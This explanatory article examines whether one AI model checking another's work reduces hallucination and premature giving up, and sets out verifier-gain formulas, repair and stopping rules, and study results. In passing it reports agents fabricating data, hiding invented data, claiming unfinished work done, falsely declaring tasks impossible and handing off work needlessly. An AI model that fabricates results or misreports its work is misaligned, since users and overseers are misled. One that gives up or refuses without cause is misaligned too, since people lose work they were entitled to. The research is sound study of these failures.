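# Whether one AI model checking another reduces hallucination and giving up too early

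## What does it mean for one model to check another?

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (roughly a short word or part of one) at a time. With tools for editing files and running commands, it can work as an agent, taking a step, reading the result and taking another until it stops or something stops it. Such models sometimes state false or baseless things as fact, and sometimes stop when they could still finish the task. A common remedy for both is to have a second model, or a fresh copy of the same one, check the work before anyone relies on it.

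The solver is the model that does the task, and a checker is any model that reviews the solver's work. A checker that returns written findings is a critic, and one that returns a verdict or a score is a verifier. The harness is the ordinary software that gives the models their tools, passes messages between them and determines when a run ends. The checker can be the same model as the solver. In a self-check, the solver reviews its own work in the same conversation. In a fresh-context check, the same model reviews the work in a new session, without the conversation that produced it. A cross-family check uses a model from another family, usually one made by another company.

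### One task from request to acceptance

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes the log of a small coding job that goes through every stage. The task was to write a regular expression, a pattern for searching text, that finds the dates in log lines containing an IP address. The solver, MiniMax-M2.5, wrote a pattern, tested it, saved it to a file and reported that it worked.

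A critic from another model family, Qwen3.7-Plus, then started with an empty conversation. It received the request, the solver's changes, and access to the sandbox, the isolated computer where the solver had worked. It could run commands there but was not allowed to alter the work. The critic made up a log line, "logged 2024-05-20 from 192.168.1.1", and ran the pattern on it. The pattern should have returned the date but returned nothing. The critic reported that the work met seven of the eight requirements and fell short on the other because the pattern missed a date that came before the IP address.

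The harness passed these findings to the solver, whose first rewrite also failed. After about ten more debugging steps, the solver saved a pattern that matched the critic's line. Under the experiment's rules, the harness accepted this version without a second review. The pattern then passed the benchmark's own tests, which are not part of the loop. In a comparison run without a critic, the same model wrote 39 tests for its pattern, which passed them all but failed the benchmark. The model had assumed that the address comes first when writing both the pattern and the tests.

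### Making things up and giving up

A hallucination is a statement presented as fact that is false or has no basis, including an invented source, function or test result. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the word for plausible falsehoods. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the day and month of Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Models can also hallucinate on simple reasoning tasks. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one.

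In coding work, agents often invent results. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave agents a sensor data file that contained nine column headings but no readings. A Claude model reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows, quoted a bearing temperature of 62.3°C and drew up a maintenance schedule. *PRBench* (2026), a test in which agents reproduce physics papers, describes a less blatant version. The agent writes a plausible simulation, but when the code crashes or runs too slowly, it fills the output files with hard-coded values or hand-fitted curves in the right format.

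Premature abandonment means stopping while the task is still doable, and it takes three forms. One is dropping a line of work that was going well. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) found that when reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, got an answer wrong, a notable share of their early thoughts were correct. The models had moved on without finishing them. This is now called underthinking, which *SteadyThought* (2026) defines as abandoning a thought that could have led to the right answer. *SmartSwitch* (2025) points out that a model has to be able to leave a dead end, so the problem is switching too hastily. In coding, a solver can write a correct fix midway through a run and later edit it away. *Termination Lag* (2026) credits Kim and colleagues with showing that this happens.

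A solver may also wrongly call the task impossible. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to prove a true theorem, replied that it was not a theorem and gave an invalid counterexample. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set up a coding sandbox to fail twice and then recover. In ten runs the agent handed the job to a human without writing any code, although the sandbox would have worked on another try. How common this is depends on the setting. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) found only one false claim of impossibility in 1,440 attempts at solvable planning problems. When the problems were unsolvable, the systems noticed in only 32 of 360 attempts. Those systems included the fairly old GPT-4o, but the usual error there was to keep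 working on an impossible problem.

The remaining form is declaring unfinished work done. In one of Zhang and colleagues' runs, a model asked to set up a web server installed the program, listed the remaining steps and stopped. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) gives an example from scientific reasoning in which the model stated a hypothesis and what would refute it, then ended its turn after about 65 seconds with "Ready for your next instruction", without running any experiment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has seen some models wrap up early as they near what they take to be the limit on how much text they can hold, and calls this "context anxiety".

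Sometimes "I don't know" is the right response. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) separates whether a task is feasible from whether a particular agent succeeds at it. Feasibility depends on the request and the environment. An agent should stop and name the missing file if a file it needs does not exist, but it has given up too early if the file is there and it did not look. When a model must answer from memory, the equivalent test is whether it has the knowledge, so a model that never learned Kalai's birthday should say that it doesn't know.

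An honest stop also has to come after a reasonable effort. For each fault they planted, Chen and colleagues specified what an agent must have seen before a handoff counts as justified. If a software package is missing, for example, the agent must have seen the error message and also have tried and failed to install or download the package. A checker that reads "this cannot be done" can therefore look for that specific evidence.

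### Three uses of a check

In the simplest use, the solver attempts the task several times and the checker picks which result to keep. *VeriHarness* (2026) does this with the same model in both roles. One checking process investigates where the attempts disagree, and another challenges what they agree on, because several attempts can share a mistake. A fresh session then uses the evidence from both to choose a result and list revisions.

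The regular expression example showed a second use of checking, which is to send work back for repair. The solver acts on the criticism, so it matters what happens when the criticism is wrong. The lecture slides *Models should verify each other*, from UT Austin, give the example of a bug that leaks one customer's stored data to another. The critic numbers its findings, and the solver must respond to each finding once, by fixing, disputing, investigating or acknowledging it. In one finding, the critic claims that no test covers two customers who share a user number. The solver disputes this by pointing to the test that does, and adds that the old code fails it. Any serious disagreement still open after a fixed number of rounds goes to a human.

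A check can also keep a run from ending. A completion gate is a harness rule that reopens the work when the solver tries to finish, and some coding products let users add one. The gate doesn't need a checker. In one of Zhang and colleagues' designs, the harness sends the solver a message that an automated verification has found the task incomplete, although no verification has taken place. On the regular-expression job, this message led MiniMax-M2.5 to run more tests, including a line in which the date came first, and to fix the failure that line exposed. But the solver had to find the fault without help, whereas the critic had given it a failing example.

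When a check's verdict decides whether an answer is accepted, that verdict can be binding. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) requires this, so the harness enforces the verdict and the solver cannot treat it as advice. The verdict may come from a fixed rule in program code, such as a test runner, which needs no model call, or from a model answering a question that no rule can settle. Each check may reject only a limited number of times, so the solver cannot be kept working forever. If a check reaches its limit, the run ends and the user sees which check refused the answer.

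### What the checker has to go on

A checker that sees only the answer can look for contradictions and implausible claims. This gives little protection against a well-made fabrication. The reports that Yang and colleagues collected from empty data files were internally consistent and looked real. If the checker also sees the request, it can notice what is missing, such as a requirement that the solver skipped.

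The full record of the work adds the commands the solver ran, their output, the points at which it claimed success without testing, and its explanation of why its work is correct. According to the UT Austin slides, this explanation anchors the reviewer, which should be given only the change and the current code. Zhang and colleagues tried both arrangements. When they give their critic the full record, they instruct it to treat the solver's claims as hypotheses to disprove.

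Sources and tools let the checker look beyond the solver's account. If it opens the sensor file, it can see that the 2,400 rows do not exist. If it can run code, it can try an input the solver never considered, which is how the date-first line was found. Giving the checker more text to read is a poor substitute for this access. Yang and colleagues asked a model to spot misconduct using a checklist written for each scenario and either the final report or the full record. Its accuracy stayed below 85% in every condition.

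### Why the two failures pull against each other

Kalai and colleagues compare a language model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing can only help. Most tests of language models are scored this way, and a model tuned to do well on them learns to guess. Taking points off for wrong answers would discourage guessing, but a model that refuses every question is useless even though it is never wrong, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes.

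Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) show in *Honesty Is a Race* that a large enough penalty for wrong answers can train a model to decline questions it could answer. They trained a small model on school mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that score well more likely. A program compared each answer with the correct one and gave one point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. Before training, the model was right about 70% of the time when it answered, so a penalty of 2.34 points would make answering and declining score the same on average. With a quarter of that penalty, the model went on answering nearly everything. With four times that penalty, it ended up saying "I don't know" to at least 99% of new problems in both training runs, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

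The penalty for wrongly declining matters too. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), a model trained without this penalty refused many more questions that it could have answered. Both experiments changed the model itself, and warning a model about penalties has much less effect. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told 11 leading models that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer, and they still almost never declined. The risk of teaching a model to give up is therefore clearest where the checker's verdicts are used to train it.

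Forbidding a model to give up can lead it to present invented data as real. Yang and colleagues ran seven models three times each on three tasks with no data or far too little. In one version, the instructions banned stopping, asking for clarification and reporting failure until the model had produced a report. The models passed off invented data as real in 13 of 63 runs, compared with 2 of 63 when the researchers removed those instructions. The number of runs that used any made-up data was almost the same, 36 with the ban and 35 without it, so the ban mostly made the models hide what they would have done anyway. The study covered only three tasks, and the pressure came from written instructions, but a completion gate that never accepts "this cannot be done" puts similar pressure on a model.

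Making it easier to stop can also lead agents to hand off work needlessly. All ten needless handoffs that Chen and colleagues recorded came after they gave the agents a tool for calling in a human. On jobs that really were blocked, the tool worked as intended, and far fewer runs continued until they ran out of steps. Nine of the ten needless handoffs came from one model, GPT-5.6 Terra, so the tool's effect can depend on which model uses it.

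### Two ways for a checker to be wrong

A false acceptance occurs when the checker passes wrong work. A false alarm occurs when it rejects or faults correct work. Bottman and Oblomkov measured both for a small coding model that judged short Python functions, some correct and some with a single planted bug:

| | Checker passes the work | Checker faults the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Work is correct** | Right to accept: 80% | False alarm: 20% |
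| **Work is wrong** | False acceptance: 34% | Right to reject: 66% |

Each row adds up to 100%, because each rate is a share of either the correct programs or the wrong ones. The table alone does not give the chance that a program the checker passes is correct, because that also depends on how often the solver writes correct programs.

Reducing one type of error tends to increase the other. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained the same model with a large reward for proving that a program had a bug, its false acceptances fell from 34% to 7%, but its false alarms rose from 20% to 55% of correct programs. With a small reward, it passed every program.

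Which error does more harm depends on how the checker is used. When it chooses among attempts, a false alarm may discard the only good one. In repair, a false alarm sends correct work back for changes that can break it, and at a completion gate it keeps a finished run going. Even a plain request to recheck can do damage. In one of Zhang and colleagues' runs, a solver that had set up a website responded to such a request by publishing test text on the site. It never removed the text, and the site failed the benchmark. In all three uses, a false acceptance lets an error through. If that error is a mistaken claim that the task is impossible, the checker has approved the solver's decision to give up.

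## When can a check raise accuracy, and when does it lower it?

The effect of a check depends on how often the solver is right before the check and how often the checker errs. Let p be the solver's initial accuracy, t the share of right answers the checker accepts, and f the share of wrong answers it accepts (the false-acceptance rate). The false-alarm rate is 1 − t.

### What an acceptance is worth

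Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 questions right, and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones (p = 0.60, t = 0.90, f = 0.30). The checker accepts 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so 54 of the 66 answers it accepts, or 81.8%, are right. In general, the accuracy of accepted answers is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Verifier gain is this figure minus p, which here comes to 21.8 percentage points. The measure comes from Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* Subtracting p and simplifying gives

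verifier gain = p(1 − p)(t − f) / (pt + (1 − p)f)

If the solver is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, checking raises accuracy when the checker accepts a larger share of right answers (t) than of wrong ones (f), and lowers it when t is smaller than f. A checker that accepts every answer produces no gain, even though its verdicts on a 95% accurate solver would be correct 95% of the time.

The same result is easier to use as odds. Before the check, the odds that an answer is right are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. Acceptance multiplies them by t/f, which is 3, to give 4.5 to 1. Reducing false acceptances tends to help more than reducing false alarms. If the checker accepted every right answer, the accuracy of accepted answers would rise only from 81.8% to 83.3%, while halving f would raise it to 90%.

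Real checkers can have a much higher f than this. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) analysed how eight language models judged answers to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The models accepted, on average, 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. At those rates, if a solver were 60% accurate, the answers that passed the check would be 73.4% accurate.

Adding more judges and taking a majority vote helps only if it raises t by a larger factor than f. On MATH-500, going from one judge call to nine raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers by 5.2% in relative terms, and the rate for right answers by only 2.6%. A third of the wrong answers had each been accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so more votes mostly confirmed shared mistakes. The effect on final accuracy was negligible. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' mistakes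 overlapped less. Nine calls cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and raised final accuracy by 1.2 to 4.8 points, depending on how many attempts the solver made.

### Turning rejections into "I do not know"

The simplest thing to do with a rejected answer is to withhold it. For the 60% solver, this cuts wrong answers from 40% to 12% of questions and right answers from 60% to 54%. The user sees "I do not know" on the remaining 34%. In general, withholding removes wrong answers on (1 − p)(1 − f) of questions and right answers on p(1 − t) of questions.

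This check lowers the score by six points on a test that gives no points for wrong answers or blanks. It removes 6 right answers along with 28 wrong ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good.

Iyengar found that a check lowered the accuracy of a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The agent fixed 32.5% of the bugs in a single attempt. A model then filtered out the fixes it rated as likely to be wrong. The agent had no second attempt, so every good fix the filter rejected became a failure. The success rate fell to 25.1%, which means the filter rejected about 23% of the good fixes.

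### Trying again until the checker accepts

The harness can instead ask the solver for a new answer whenever the checker rejects one. Suppose for now that all questions are equally hard and that attempts are independent. The chance s that the checker accepts any one attempt is pt + (1 − p)f, or 0.66 in the example. Iyengar shows that accuracy after up to N attempts is then

(pt / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

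The first factor is the accuracy of accepted answers, and the second is the chance that the checker accepts an answer within the allowed attempts. For the 60% solver, overall accuracy is 54% with one attempt, 72.4% with two, 78.6% with three and 81.4% with five. It never exceeds 81.8%, because the search also ends when the checker accepts a wrong answer.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this limit in code. They had models write short programs, used a benchmark's original tests as the verifier, and then ran a much larger set of tests to see which accepted programs worked. Accepted programs from weaker models failed the larger set more often. For some of these models, even the accepted programs were right less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so these models cannot catch up by resampling, however many attempts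 they make.

They also penalized mistakes. A right program scored one point, submitting no program scored zero, and a wrong program that passed the original tests lost up to eight points. With a four-point penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models shown, even though extra attempts carried no penalty. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all. For the 60% solver above, this happens when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 4.5 times the reward for a right one, because an accepted answer is 4.5 times as likely to be right as wrong.

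Later attempts are less accurate than earlier ones, even though each starts afresh, because questions differ in difficulty. The solver gets through the easy questions quickly, so the remaining attempts go to hard ones, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong. In the extreme case, a 60% accurate solver always gets 60 of 100 questions right and never gets the other 40. If it resamples until the checker accepts an answer, the checker eventually passes a wrong answer to each of those 40, and accuracy ends at the original 60%. If t and f are the same for every question, differences in difficulty can only lower the 81.8% limit.

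Real tests lie between these extremes. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, averages a 27% success rate per attempt on problems from the MATH benchmark. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Verifier gain is still useful for comparing checkers. Lu and colleagues ran real resampling, with up to ten attempts, on all 144 solver-verifier pairings of 12 models. Pairs with a higher verifier gain improved more, and the correlation was stronger with ten attempts than with three.

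If the verifier returns a score, the harness can also make a fixed number of attempts and keep the one with the highest score. The limit is then the accuracy of the highest-scoring answers, which may be higher or lower than the accuracy of all accepted answers. In Iyengar's analysis, this method reached 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500 with a score combined from many verifiers, compared with about 81% for judges' verdicts. On GPQA it reached about 43%, which was worse than a single judge call.

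### When repair does more harm than good

Repair keeps the rejected answer and has the solver revise it. Suppose the revision fixes a share r of the wrong answers that the checker rejected, and damages a share d of the right ones that it rejected. Accuracy changes by

(1 − p)(1 − f)r − p(1 − t)d

For every 100 answers from the 60% solver, the checker rejects 28 wrong ones and 6 right ones. If repair fixes 40% of the rejected wrong answers (r = 0.4) and damages 30% of the rejected right ones (d = 0.3), it fixes 11.2 answers and damages 1.8, so accuracy rises to 69.4%.

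In another case, the solver is right 95% of the time, and the checker still accepts 90% of right answers but also accepts 60% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it rejects 2 wrong ones and 9.5 right ones. With the same r and d, repair fixes 0.8 answers and damages 2.85, so accuracy falls to about 93%. Most of that drop would remain with the original checker (f = 0.30), which would lower accuracy to 93.55%. With that checker and the same r and d, repair lowers accuracy once the solver is right more than about 90% of the time.

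When the solver is right 95% of the time, the checker's verdicts still carry some information, since 96.6% of the answers it accepts are right. Acting on its rejections lowers accuracy, because most of the answers it rejects are also right.

Some systems have the solver revise every answer without first judging whether it is right. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calculates that this raises accuracy only if the share of wrong answers it fixes is more than p/(1 − p) times the share of right answers it makes wrong, where p is the solver's accuracy before revision. That factor is 3 for a solver that is 75% accurate and 19 for one that is 95% accurate. For the 95% solver, revision lowers accuracy if it makes more than about 5% of the right answers wrong, even if it fixes every mistake.

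Reitich applies this to published results for GPT-4 on 200 school mathematics problems. The model got 191 right at first and 183 after reviewing its own answers. Only nine answers were wrong at first, so the review must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones. In a variant where the harness used the correct answers to have the model revise only its mistakes, the score rose to 195. GPT-4 could therefore fix some of its errors, but it did not identify them reliably enough for its own review to raise the score.

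Results for two of the models in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) show how much starting accuracy matters. Each model revised all its answers and fixed 35% of its mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B started at 17.4% accuracy on school mathematics. Revision made 19.1% of its right answers wrong, yet accuracy rose by 25.5 points because it had so few right answers to begin with. Llama-3.1-70B started at about 89% on yes-or-no reading questions. Revision made only 5.4% of its right answers wrong, but that was 159 answers, compared with 122 fixed, so accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

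In Zhang's tests of 29 open models, revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 trials on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. Zhang also trained small classifiers to choose which answers to revise. On the reading questions, one model's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it revised every answer but rose to 86.0% with the classifier. On causal reasoning, another model's accuracy rose from 56.1% to 83.7% when it revised every answer but showed no gain with the classifier. Zhang treats the classifier results as exploratory because the records do not show that all the test questions were kept out of training.

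### What changes as solvers improve

A better solver makes fewer mistakes for a check to fix and gives more right answers that a check could spoil. Its remaining mistakes also tend to be harder to spot. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. As solvers got stronger, checkers rejected a much smaller share of the wrong answers and accepted only a slightly larger share of the right ones. This is why the 95% example above used a higher f.

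Fixed tests can also miss more of a stronger model's errors. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models' accepted programs are wrong more often. Both findings can be true because a weak model writes so many wrong programs that, even if only a small share pass, they can outnumber the correct programs that pass.

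Stronger models' mistakes may also be harder to repair. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) hypothesizes that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. Calculation slips, which a model can often fix by redoing the arithmetic, made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but 22% of those from the stronger DeepSeek model. A larger share of DeepSeek's errors were in how it set up the problem. Over three rounds of review, GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors and DeepSeek corrected 20%. With so few models, this is only suggestive, but a lower r would make repair even less worthwhile.

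Withholding answers also loses more right answers for each wrong one removed when the solver is more accurate. For the 95% solver, it removes 2 wrong answers and 9.5 right ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 4.75 times as much harm as a right one does good. For the 60% solver, the threshold was about a fifth.

Checking can remain useful as models improve, because the p in these formulas is accuracy on the tasks at hand, and people give stronger models harder tasks. A checker can also improve, especially if it can run code or open sources. But error rates measured with last year's solver may not hold for this year's, and Iyengar advises measuring them again whenever the solver changes.

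### Why repeated rounds can mislead

Many systems repeat the check and the repair until the checker accepts the answer. Each round raises the share of accepted answers, whether or not the answers improve. With the 95% solver, the checker accepts 88.5% of answers at first. After one repair of the rejected answers and a second check, it has accepted 97.6%, but accuracy has fallen from 95% to about 93%. Some of the answers damaged by the repair passed the second check, and the harness does not recheck accepted answers.

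If the harness repairs every answer in every round and r and d stay fixed, accuracy moves towards r/(r + d), whatever its starting value. With r at 0.4 and d at 0.3, that is 57%. A solver that starts below this level improves with each round, and one that starts above it gets worse. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives a curve of this kind, in which the gap between accuracy and its final level shrinks by a fixed fraction each round. Its predictions, calculated from a single round, closely matched models' accuracy over several rounds.

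*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces VRR-Stop, a method that uses the same balance to decide when to stop repairing. It takes four parameters, which are the chances that the checker accepts a right answer (t), that it accepts a wrong one (f), that repair fixes a wrong answer (r) and that repair damages a right one (d). VRR-Stop also tracks the probability that the current answer is right (b), starting from the solver's usual accuracy. In each round, the harness asks the checker for eight verdicts on the answer and updates b by Bayes' rule. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is right by t/f, and each rejection multiplies them by (1 − t)/(1 − f).

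Let b be the harness's estimate of the probability that the current answer is right, r the chance that a repair fixes a wrong answer, and d the chance that a repair damages a right one. Another repair would change the probability that the answer is right by (1 − b)r − bd, which is positive only when b is below r/(r + d). The harness therefore repairs the answer when b is below that threshold and submits it otherwise. After a repair, it updates b to account for the chance of a fix or of damage, then starts another round.

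In the running example, the harness should repair an answer if the probability that it is right falls below the 57% cut-off. A rejection by the checker lowers that probability to 18% for an answer from the 60% solver, so the harness should repair it. For an answer from the 95% solver, the probability is still 83% after a rejection, so the harness should submit it anyway. A second independent rejection would lower the probability to 54%, just below the cut-off. But verdicts are often not independent, as with the MATH-500 judges, and treating them as if they were shifts the estimate too far.

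Wu and colleagues tested the method on several tasks, mostly with small open models. The repairing model ordinarily saw the same problem as the other models, but in a stress test they changed numbers or conditions in its copy while the checker kept the original. In one case, a charge applied every 10 minutes, and the solver correctly calculated a total of 75 dollars. The checker accepted this answer in only four of eight verdicts. The repairing model's copy said every 17 minutes, so it changed the answer to 40 dollars, which the checker accepted in six of eight verdicts.

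The table gives final accuracy on school mathematics problems. VRR-Guard is a simpler fallback that needs no error estimates. It replaces an answer only if the new version gets at least five more of the eight votes.

| Model and setup | No repair | Always five repairs | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, stress test | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
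| Qwen2.5-7B, stress test | 87.5% | 7.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, stress test | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

In the ordinary setup, the first round of repair damaged only 2% of right answers, and simply repairing five times worked best. In the first stress test, VRR-Stop beat five forced repairs by 60.6 points. It beat no repair, the more informative comparison, by 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. Its main benefit was avoiding harm, which it did with Qwen2.5-7B by never repairing anything.

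VRR-Stop failed badly with Llama-3-8B as the checker, which accepted 39% of right answers and 36% of wrong ones. VRR-Stop estimates the checker's error rates from the pattern of repeated verdicts, without knowing which answers are right, and this pattern is almost uninformative when t and f are so close. It estimated the false-alarm rate at 7.7%, when it was actually 60.9%, so it acted on rejections and repaired good answers. A harness designer can guard against this by first comparing t and f on a labelled sample. VRR-Stop already needs up to 300 labelled pairs of answers, from before and after a repair, to estimate r and d.

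### Putting a limit on false alarms

A checker can also monitor an agent while it works and end runs that seem bound to fail. A false alarm then stops a run that would have succeeded, so the check itself causes the agent to give up too early. Checking after every step makes this more likely, because a good run has to pass every check.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) turns the scores from any verifier into a stopping rule that limits false alarms. It starts from a calibration set of past runs with known outcomes. One part trains a simple statistical model to estimate, at each step, how much more likely the scores so far are in a failed run than in a successful one. For each successful run in the other part, the method records the highest value this ratio reached. It then sets the alarm threshold high enough that few successful runs would cross it at any point.

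The user picks two numbers, α and δ. The threshold will then flag at most a share α of successful runs, with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee holds for any verifier, however poor, and for runs of any length, if new runs resemble those in the calibration set. It also requires at least log δ / log(1 − α) successful runs to set the threshold. With α at 9% and δ at 1%, which together keep the overall false-alarm rate within 10%, the minimum is 49. With fewer, the method never raises an alarm. Sadhuka and colleagues found that a few hundred calibration runs were enough for good results.

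On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, the limit on the share of successful runs flagged was 40%. Using the verifier's raw scores as probabilities flagged 60% of successful runs and caught 84% of failures, while E-valuator flagged 31% of successful runs and caught 78% of failures. On MATH, ending runs early with E-valuator reduced token use to 84% of the original amount, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49%.

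The guarantee covers only false alarms. In the terms used above, it keeps t high but does not limit f, which was still 22% on HotpotQA. With a poor verifier, E-valuator would meet the guarantee but let most failures through. If the user swaps the roles of successful and failed runs, the procedure can limit missed failures instead, but it no longer limits how many good runs it ends.

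## Should the checker be a different or a stronger model?

How often a checker makes mistakes depends on which model does the checking and whose work it checks. Replacing a self-check with a review by another company's best model changes three things: the reviewer doesn't see the conversation that produced the work, it was trained differently, and it may be more capable. If it finds more errors, any of these differences could be the reason. The three changes also differ in price, since the first needs only a new session of the same model.

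### Early results on self-checks

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again, with no outside information. GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers to 183, the result Reitich analysed, and then to 178 after a second review. Weaker models lost more, with Llama-2-70B falling from 62% to 43.5% on school mathematics and GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 38.1% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Many of the wrong options in the multiple-choice test look relevant, and Huang and colleagues suggest that asking for a review made the model more likely to choose one of them.

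Earlier experiments had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues traced some of these to test setups that used the correct answers to decide when to stop. With that help, GPT-3.5's score rose to 89.7% on the everyday-knowledge questions, but those questions were multiple-choice, so an instruction to try again ruled out one option. Other gains came from a weak first prompt. In a constrained writing task, self-correction had raised scores from 53.0 to 61.1 because the review prompt explained the task more fully than the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues moved that explanation into the original prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

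Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed this research up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets a model correct itself on general tasks. They identified feedback as the weak point, because models were poor at finding their own mistakes. Self-correction worked when the model had reliable outside information, such as the result of running its code, or when developers had trained it to self-correct using a lot of data. It also worked on a few unusually suitable tasks, such as those whose answers split into parts that the model can check one by one.

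### Self-checks with newer models

Later results are better, mostly where an answer is easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues had five models revise their own answers in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026). One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which is hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. Revision raised DeepSeek V3.1's success rate from 78.6% to 92.7% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%, and no model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the formulas. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected wrong answers on 10.6% of the questions but spoiled right ones on 9.3%, so its accuracy rose only from 34.2% to 35.4%.

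Pooled over the five models, revision helped on every benchmark, a clear change from 2023. On one large reasoning benchmark, Stav and colleagues also found bigger gains on the subtasks that two other models had rated as easier to verify. But models sometimes revise just for the sake of changing something. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns when told to reconsider, and its score dropped.

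The wording of the instruction to revise also affects the result. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for revising the same answers to yes-or-no reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral instruction lowered it the least, and instructions that pushed the models to switch answers made more correct answers wrong than they corrected.

Reasoning models do much of their checking before they answer. Lu and colleagues searched solvers' outputs for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong". These appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% of outputs from DeepSeek-R1 models, but in only 1–2% of outputs from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families. Although the phrases don't prove that the checks worked, they may explain why the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from judging their own finished answers, while the older families gained a little.

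Zhang's results for reasoning models are mixed. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 of its wrong answers but changed 31 right ones to wrong, while a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model improved its accuracy by 6.5 points. The Phi result is a poor guide to normal use because the test harness cut off the model's initial reasoning at 1,024 tokens on about half the problems, so it was sometimes reviewing unfinished work.

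### What a fresh context can do

A model may know enough to spot an error but still fail to correct it because the error is in its own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by planting the same mistake in two places. In one version, the model appeared to have already said that 1 + 1 is 3, and it could continue from there. In the other, the user made the same claim. Everything else was identical, so a model that corrected the user but not itself must have known enough to catch the error.

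Tsui tested 14 open models without reasoning training, on mistakes ranging from simple sums to flawed multi-step solutions. On average, they were 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the mistake was in their own text. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed 89.3% of this gap. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 11.7% of the time, and "Wait" raised that to 86.8%, slightly above its score with reasoning on.

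Training is the likely reason models correct their own text less often than the user's. Tsui counted words that signal a correction, such as "Wait" and "Hold on", in public training data. The typical example in ordinary data sets had none. In two large sets of reasoning-model output, the typical example had 30 in one set and 170 in the other. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning sets cut the gap by 76%. Models trained to reason show little or no gap, and some correct their own text slightly more often than the user's.

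A fresh-context check makes the same change as Tsui's second version, because the checker sees the solver's answer as someone else's text. But the benefit on real mistakes is much smaller than 64.5%. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected errors in a user's message, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, and a new session does not supply it. Tsui's test also contained only wrong statements, so a model that challenges whatever a user says would do well on it but raise many false alarms as a checker in practice.

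### Checkers from the same family and from other families

Lu and colleagues compared the choices on a larger scale, using 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and nine benchmarks covering logic, puzzles, matrix multiplication, mathematics and factual knowledge. Models checked their own answers, those of other models in their family, and those of models from different families. Each checker saw the problem and the solver's answer, reasoned about them, and judged the answer correct or incorrect.

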